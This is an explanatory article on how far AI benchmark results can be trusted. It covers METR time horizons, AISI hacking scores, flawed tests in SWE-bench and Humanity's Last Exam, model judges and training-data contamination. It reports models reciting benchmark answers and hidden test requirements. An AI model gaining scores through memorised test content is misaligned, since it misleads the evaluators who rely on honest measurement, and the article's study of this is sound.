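The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

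AISI has applied the idea to hacking. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

### What the time horizon assumes

The method depends on at least five assumptions, and people at METR have raised many of the objections themselves.

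1. Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds fairly well for METR's software tasks, but not everywhere. In a list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) cites OpenAI's finding on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, that a job's price was unrelated to whether a model could do it. Price ought to be a decent stand-in for hours of work, and the METR researcher who wrote the list still doesn't know why it failed. Even where the method works, horizons vary enormously between fields. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

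2. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On their account, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit. Oddly, METR's published horizons almost exactly match the general ability scores from their model, once rescaled. They think those scores may be a perfectly good measure of ability, but that if the true relationship bends, "time horizon" is the wrong name for them.

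3. Capable models almost never fail very easy tasks. In practice they sometimes do, and the logistic curve has to flatten to accommodate the slips. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve now fitted the data. A measure of ability probably shouldn't go down when performance improves.

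4. The human times are right. METR estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length, which is a lot of noise. One correction for it lowers the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, partly because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. The people METR hires are new to each project, too, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

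5. It is enough to compare agents with people at a single pass mark and a single budget. METR's note on metrics discusses alternatives. Some tasks have a natural sliding scale, such as how much faster a program runs after the agent has worked on it. A "continuous time horizon" would record how long a person needs to match the agent's actual score. It gets more out of each attempt, but the testers have to know how people's scores grow with time, which is expensive to find out. Agents also tend to do better with larger token budgets, and an "expenditure horizon" takes that into account by finding the largest sum of money at which an agent still does at least as well as a person who has the same amount to spend. It has no finite value if the agent wins at every price, and it is unstable if the two improve at similar rates.

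These objections weaken individual horizons more than the trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, whereas doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would be an exception. The doubling time might change if METR's stronger professionals had taken on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

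METR revised the test in November 2026 and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks, which were scarce, and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One of these tasks was to design a new AI evaluation. METR's staff scored the models' designs and judged none of them useful. It is hard to see how a logistic curve could capture such a result without a person deciding what counts as a pass.

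### Error bars

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 falls well within the interval for Opus 4.5.

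METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own data, refitting the curve to each sample and measuring how much the result varies. It samples families of related tasks first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This order matters because models tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together. Twenty variations on one puzzle therefore provide much less information than twenty unrelated puzzles, and treating them as unrelated makes the error bars too narrow. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

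METR thinks the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, often accounting for a factor of two in either direction. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this excluded a few optimisation problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is noise from using a small set of tasks.

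### GPT-5.5 against Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks can't support a ranking of the top two models. In the results published in April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had "outperformed" Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks. The Decoder also put GPT-5.5 ahead, but added that the gap was within the margin of error.

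If all four models made the same number of attempts, the smallest number that could produce all four percentages is 105 per model, which could be five attempts at each of 21 tasks. In that case, GPT-5.5 passed 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, so a difference of three attempts would determine which of the two ranked higher.

The table shows approximate 95% intervals for 21 tasks with five attempts each. The correct width of these intervals depends on how similar the attempts at each task are.

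| Attempts at the same task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% to 80% | 60% to 77% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 56% to 86% | 53% to 84% |
| Always the same result | 52% to 91% | 49% to 88% |

Nguyen and Fithian found that most sets of attempts are unanimous, which suggests that the top row is too optimistic. But the intervals overlap almost completely in every row.

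Overlapping intervals don't settle which model is better, though, because both models attempted the same kind of task and probably found many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and averaging the differences, which largely cancels out each task's general difficulty. Suppose the attempts have a correlation of 0.5, as in the middle row, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7 across tasks. Without pairing, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview runs from about −19 to +24 percentage points. With pairing, it narrows to about −9 to +15, so Mythos Preview could still be the better model. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is between 11 and 35 points, so that ranking looks reliable.

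Another reason not to read much into 2.8 points is that Mythos Preview's own score differed by more than that between two AISI reports published in the same month. The earlier report gave it 73% on expert-level tasks. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in the tasks.

The full runs of the 32-step attack are even weaker evidence. Two identical models, each with a 25% chance of completing the attack on any attempt, would finish with different counts out of ten about four times in five. In later testing, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time, according to a standard test (Fisher's exact test).

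*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from AISI researchers, handles data like this more systematically by using hierarchical Bayesian models. It is designed for evaluations with random outputs, several nested levels and expensive runs. A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together: attempts within tasks, tasks within categories, and categories within the whole test. Suppose a test has only two web-exploitation tasks and an agent passes both. Its raw score in that category is 100%, but two tasks are too few to make that a reliable estimate. A hierarchical model moves the estimate towards the agent's results in other categories, and moves it further when the category has fewer tasks.

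This is most helpful when testers want to draw conclusions about a small category, or when some tasks have many more attempts than others. It can't correct for tasks that are unlike real attacks, and using results from other categories is a mistake if the skills have little in common. But it lets testers report the probability that one model is better than another, which is more useful than declaring a winner. That probability would be about two in three for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, on the assumptions used above for the paired comparison and with no prior reason to favour either.

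## How often is the marking wrong?

Error bars don't account for marking mistakes. If a marker rejects a correct answer, repeating the test narrows the error bars without correcting the score. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly avoid this problem because marking one means comparing two strings of characters. Software fixes, science questions and written answers are much harder to mark.

### How hidden tests mark a software fix

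SWE-bench takes its bug reports and fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. Each fix came with tests, which are short programs that run the code and check what it does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the marking. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its version of the code must then pass every test in two sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

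Developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, but there is usually more than one way to fix a problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct fixes, of which 45 differed from the developer's version and some changed a different part of the code. Tests designed around one solution may reject another good one, or miss a mistake that the developer never made.

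In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct fixes that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 of those 500 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for things that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

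One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that its diagram-drawing program ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions the name. A model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails with an import error before the tests can check its work.

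In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developer's change fixed three bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% is a share of 138 tasks, not of the whole benchmark, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model can pass those 82 from the description alone, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

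That ceiling is approximate, since a model might guess the missing name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. The audit could also have missed flaws in the other 362 tasks. Because o3 could reliably pass them, their tests accept at least one fix, but that fix might not be correct. OpenAI started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good fixes than tests that accept bad ones.

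### Wrong fixes that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) looked for wrong fixes that had been marked correct. They had a language model write extra tests for parts of the code that the original tests didn't reach. They then had it invent wrong fixes that still passed, and write more tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing fixes from the 30 leading agents, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

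Their main example comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, using a function that accepts only text. The original test tries only a text password, so it passed 25 fixes that would fail if the password were stored as, say, a number. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so an engineer on OpenAI's audit might have said that the *new* test checks for an unstated requirement.

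Yu and colleagues did try to avoid this. They used a model to find and loosen tests that were tied too closely to the developer's solution, and had three models vote on whether alternative fixes were equivalent to it. Even so, Wu and colleagues caution that additional tests can reject valid alternatives as well as expose missed faults. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis in which 12.75% of 251 fixes were wrong but passed, and a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong. One in five therefore looks like the high end of a plausible range, although these studies examined different agents and used different methods. (None of them asked whether the project's maintainers would have accepted the fixes.)

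The two kinds of error can cancel out. The top agent originally passed 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%), but the stronger tests overturned 83 of those passes. If it had also failed all 82 of OpenAI's flawed tasks only because of the tests, correct marking would give it 78.6%, even though 165 of its 500 original marks were wrong. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a believable total is poor evidence that the marking is good.

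Errors like these don't affect every agent equally, either. Yu and colleagues counted 30 changes of rank among the 30 agents.

### The replacement had the same problem

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer, harder tasks. Eight days later, Yu and colleagues reported that their method had strengthened the tests for about the same share of tasks in a sample from Pro as in Verified. Agents scored far lower on Pro, but its tests were no better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

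OpenAI then audited Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later, undated post, reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers separately reviewed each task. That review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

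The audit again found tests that rejected good fixes, but it also found tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

We can't conclude that the highest honest score on Pro is 70%. A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unflagged, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they called broken. Incomplete fixes could account for at most about 69 of these. In the remaining 36 or more, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer, or the task was less broken than the engineers thought.

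The percentages could be too high or too low. The engineers saw only tasks that were already under suspicion, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. Nobody examined the 445 tasks that cleared the filter as closely, so any faults in those tasks are missing from both counts.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A written exam has no tests to run, so accurate marking depends on the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, in over a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that HLE's builders, led by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, and didn't expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

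If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question goes on to the reviewers. The builders logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and in about 13,000 of them the models' answers were marked wrong. Suppose that each attempt was a different question and that only 5% had wrong answer keys. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would reach the reviewers and make up about 27% of what they saw.

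In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against the scientific literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to examine 321 text-only questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

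HLE's creators responded with their own figures. A review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts on each, found disagreement with the official answer on about 18%. Counting every question on which at least one expert disagreed would raise the figure to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. For the whole exam, they estimated 15.4% after an audit of 200 questions. They also argued that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

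The reply explains a good part of the gap, but 18% is still nearly one question in five. An answer based on unpublished experiments may well be right, but people using the exam have no way to check it. The builders' own audits also included the question's author in the discussion until everyone agreed, and authors may not be the best judges of their own work.

The builders had already offered rewards for finding errors, and they promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, approving 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which plays no part in the marking, so not all 1,143 revised questions had caused models to be marked wrongly.

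One of the wrong official answers was to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another determines how much of it is accepted. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the same model were used for both steps. The official answer was less than 1, on the grounds that different calculation routines on the chip give slightly different numbers. But the question was about the algorithm, for which the answer is exactly 1.

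The corrections raised models' scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Unlike the weak software tests, the faulty questions had not changed the order of the seven models that Zhai and colleagues list on the full exam.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues ran several models eight times on each question to help find errors, and used models to suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they tended to favour the models' answers, scores would rise even where the corrections were wrong.

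### Checking a model judge

HLE uses a small OpenAI model, o3-mini, to decide whether a final answer matches the key. This is a fairly easy task, such as recognising that 0.5 and ½ are the same. A model judging open-ended answers has to assess their content, and *LLM judges on trial*, from the AI Security Institute, describes several known biases in such judges, including that they tend to give higher grades to answers from their own model family and may prefer longer answers.

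The full method is in Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), *Skewed Score*. A human expert and the judge grade the same set of answers, and the researchers fit a regression to all the grades. In a simple version,

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here φ is an underlying score that the regression converts into a grade from 1 to 10. The "grader" variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the expert, so a negative β₁ means the judge is harsher. The "model" variable is likewise +1 for one of the two models that wrote the answers and −1 for the other. Researchers can add terms for answer length, for each question, and for each pairing of judge and model. The pairing terms show whether a judge favours models from its own family.

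This is more informative than a single measure of agreement. In one worked example, agreement between human and model graders is below zero, mostly because the models are consistently harsher. Agreement rises substantially once the researchers subtract that difference. The distinction matters because a judge that is always harsh can still rank two models correctly, while an erratic one may not. However, Dubois and colleagues simulated all their data, so their examples show how the method works but not how good real judges are.

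*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, compares AI marking with human marking. Five people independently marked a set of sample answers, and GPT-4.1 marked them using five different sets of instructions. With the best instructions, its grades exactly matched the human ones 87.4% of the time, while one person's grades matched another's 88.6% of the time. Choosing the best of five sets slightly overstates GPT-4.1's agreement with people, but the worst set still produced 85.2%.

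A result like that is encouraging for answers that ordinary markers can assess, but in virology the human graders used for comparison need to be virologists. In tests by the research organisation RAND, giving a model a single rubric worked better than more complicated grading methods, and in several cases the model matched or beat non-expert human graders. Matching or beating non-experts is a low standard for a question about a failed virus culture. AISI expects automated graders to agree more with experts as models improve, but it doubts that the need for a clear description of a correct answer will go away.

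### What marking errors do to a score

Whether errors raise or lower a score depends on how good the model is. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that a marker accepts, *r* the share of wrong answers it rejects, and θ the model's true score. The recorded score is then

*p* = *a*θ + (1 − *r*)(1 − θ)

The table shows the effect of a marker that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones.

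| True score | Lost through correct answers rejected | Gained through wrong answers accepted | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 9 points | 18.5% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points | 52.5% |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 1 point | 86.5% |

The same marker gives models too high a score when their true score is below about 67%, and too low a score when it is above that. In a test of dangerous skills, it would therefore underrate the most capable models, which most need safeguards.

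If researchers know *a* and *r*, they can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

θ = (*p* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

For a recorded score of 86.5%, the formula returns 90%. Researchers have to estimate *a* and *r* from a sample of answers whose correct marks they know, and the correction is only as accurate as those estimates. It also works badly with a poor judge. If *a* and *r* are both 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of 2 points in the recorded score becomes an error of 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a further problem when the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In its biology results, diagnostic checks could detect an unreliable comparison but couldn't correct it.

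The same number of faulty tasks matters more as scores rise. If a model scores 30% on SWE-bench Verified and fails all 82 of the flawed tasks, they make up 23% of its 350 failures. If it scores 80.9%, they make up 86% of its roughly 96 failures, so anyone studying those failures to find out what the model can't do would mostly be looking at flawed tasks.

Faulty tasks also hide progress. OpenAI began its February audit because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The failure rate across all tasks therefore fell by about a quarter. But if every pass was on one of the 418 other tasks, the failure rate on those tasks fell by more than two thirds, from about 10% to 3%.

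## Had the model seen the answers in training?

Even perfect marking shows only that an answer is right, not how the model arrived at it. AI companies train their models on vast amounts of text from the public web, which includes many benchmarks' questions and answers, and discussions of both. Because of this contamination, a model may score well from memory.

### Degrees of contamination

Suppose a benchmark includes a capture-the-flag challenge from a 2021 contest. In the worst case, the training data contains the flag. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that make up an entire hacking session, including the target's responses, and then output a flag they memorised in training. The data might instead contain the challenge files but no solution, which is probably much less help. It might contain a player's write-up of how they solved the challenge. Or it might contain hundreds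 of write-ups of similar challenges but nothing about this one.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which training the model Qwen3-32B on contest write-ups raised its scores on three standard hacking benchmarks by 13.1 percentage points. Human hackers also learn from write-ups of other challenges, so this could be a real gain in skill. It would be contamination if the write-ups covered challenges in the benchmarks, and the survey calls for standard procedures to keep the two apart.

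Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the precaution that would have prevented it. Keeping a test secret stops a model from training on the questions, but not on the material behind them. Their example is a private test of clinical genomics whose questions come from published case reports. Nobody leaked the test, but a model may well have trained on the reports. A private hacking test drawn from a vulnerability database has the same weakness. Secrecy doesn't help either if a question follows such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. (Agents can also look answers up during a test, which is a separate problem.)

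### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for text from a test. *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents a small language model, looked for word sequences that appeared in both the test questions and the training data, then compared the model's scores on questions with more and less overlap. It counted a question as "clean" if the overlap was under 20%, so the model could still have seen part of a clean question in training.

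Searching training data for the wording of test questions misses rephrased versions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because companies rarely publish their training data.

Test builders can also add a canary string, a random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the string, and OpenAI recommends that they filter strictly for such strings. The filter misses documents that discuss the test without including the string, and someone who explains a test question on a blog is unlikely to copy the string. If a model can recite the string, some marked text probably got into the training data.

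### Asking a model to recite the test

Another approach is to test what the model can reproduce. Alongside its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and its methods included writing the start of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail the other model had revealed. A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases.

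All three models reproduced some original fixes or task text, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** had only a task's ID to go on. It produced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.
- **GPT-5.2** had a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the fix, which also covers a missing password. The hint gives away half of this, and a good programmer might guess the rest.
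- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But these are lines that the fix *deleted*, so they had been part of the public code beforehand. Reciting them shows that the model had memorised some of the project's code, not necessarily that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks on which the probe succeeded. A failed probe would be weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the answer, since GPT-5 may not have found the right prompt. The same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word.

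*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Base models haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants, and they tend to continue after they have answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers, though none of these were in the prompt. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo ("examble"). It also reproduced 35% of GPQA's main set, so writing questions that a web search can't answer doesn't prevent a model from training on the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and nothing from GPQA.

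The researchers also looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had memorised hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to write a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although they aren't in the task description. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model could have made an educated guess. But guessing less easily explains why an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in the model's answers on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

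### How far does exposure raise a score?

A model that can recite a test must have seen it in training, but reciting it doesn't show how much that exposure raised the model's score. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that a model may have trained on a question without its behaviour changing. It might also recite an answer it could have worked out anyway.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* puts a limit on the effect by marking every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models, and its score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K falls from 91 to 17. But a model that can recite an easy problem can probably solve it too, so 17 is far too low an estimate of ERNIE's ability. If the probe caught every leak, ERNIE's GSM8K score without leaks would be between 17 and 91.

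GPT-5.2's 31 passes on nearly impossible SWE-bench tasks are just as hard to interpret. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning includes the detail that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. That might come from memory of the benchmark, but it could also come from Django's release notes. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but contamination didn't necessarily inflate the score by 6.2 points. A model that fixes the problem as described should pass, and memory may only have helped GPT-5.2 get past faulty tests. That would put an equally good model without the memory at a disadvantage, so it would distort comparisons between models more than GPT-5.2's own score.

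To measure the effect properly, researchers have to contaminate a model themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. These models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models' scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never trained on the test.

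These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without having seen the answers, so they could gain only from memory. A more capable model has less to gain on questions it can already answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which already had some skill. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples. Another trained on slightly fewer examples, including three copies of six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean version. The 10.8-point gain was very uneven, with the score nearly doubling on one mathematics contest, from 21.7% to 40%, and staying at 77.5% on another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

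The effect of leaked questions also depends on when the model saw them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh data weakened it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) studied whether models forget leaked questions and found that the effect was still statistically significant for questions that had appeared 144 times.

### Rewriting the tasks

Researchers can check a finished model by testing it on new or altered questions of the same kind and seeing whether its score drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops could come from contamination, but the altered tasks might also be harder. Testing a model known never to have trained on the original tasks would help to settle this, but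 the comparison doesn't include one.

The same difficulty arises with hacking challenges. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, rewrote 16 public challenges from Cybench and Intercode, a similar benchmark, without changing the weakness to exploit. Renaming the variables and functions made little difference. Success fell to 64% when they combined several kinds of redundant code, and to 28% when they scrambled the program with an obfuscation tool. But scrambled code is harder for anyone to read, so those drops are poor evidence of memorisation. The renaming result doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model that had learned the trick from a write-up could still use it.

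Two tests that compare real vulnerabilities with altered copies seem to disagree. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that detect a given flaw in code. Changing the names in 100 tasks reduced how often two models recalled the original vulnerability's exact catalogue number, from 10% to 1% of cases for one model and from 8% to 1% for the other. Yet their success rates fell by only 3 and 2 percentage points, a difference of a few tasks that could easily be chance.

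*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers collected flaws in which a program breaks its own rules about who may do what. In Graylog, a log-management program, an ordinary user could create an access token in an administrator's name. The researchers renamed Graylog "operations-console" and disguised other identifying details. When they restored the product names and version numbers for 20 flaws, without revealing the flaws themselves, the success rate of six agents rose from 21% to 41%. For one program, Copyparty, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

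This is probably because the agents had different things to work out. CheckerBench gives the agent the original fix, which shows what was wrong. Yang and colleagues' agents had to find the flaw, and remembering something about the product helped them start looking. It could also mislead them. After the name Gitea was restored, one model pursued unrelated past flaws in that product. The doubling comes from a single attempt per agent, flaw and setting, on 20 flaws chosen to include both successes and failures, so the effect on other flaws could be quite different.

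### Testing on flaws disclosed after the cutoff

Most models have a training cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. If a model does much better on flaws disclosed before that date than on later ones, it may be remembering the earlier flaws. The large vulnerability benchmark *CyberGym* (2025) found no significant difference for four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. But there were only 88 later flaws, of which it reproduced 11, so its true rate on such flaws could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%, and the test could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

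*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports slightly lower success rates on later Linux flaws than on earlier ones, with a drop from 48.3% to 45.2% in one configuration and from 58.6% to 52.4% in another. The percentages are consistent with 58 earlier flaws and 42 later ones. If those counts are right, the larger drop of 6.2 points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

Each new model also leaves fewer later flaws to test on. Of CheckerBench's 300 flaws, only three entered the public catalogue after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) found only three suitable flaws among its 40 and sensibly gives no overall comparison. Dates can also mislead, since a fix may be public long before the official announcement. Even so, *JavaVulBench* (2026) asks its users to report a score on the later flaws next to the full score, which at least lets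 readers see the difference.

Live contests supply new tasks in larger numbers. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five hacking contests that were still running, before anyone had published solutions. The agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, which uses contests from 2017 to 2023. Ratings on a contest-tracking site suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are crude and that difficulty can't be separated from contamination. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash are all old now, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models.

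Many tests still use old exercises. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) report in *Big Enough to Break Out* that an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 broke into all three of their practice machines. Walkthroughs for all three are public, and the researchers warn that the agent's success doesn't prove it reasoned its way in.

Test designers can avoid some of this by setting tasks whose solutions haven't been published. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), agents receive an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. For many of the 898 tasks, no complete attack is widely available. In one case, GPT-5.4 built an attack from a browser flaw first reported in October 2025, after its training cutoff, so it can't have memorised the solution. However, several standard defences were off, and we can't estimate from one case how often a model could do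 this.

### When is prior knowledge part of the skill?

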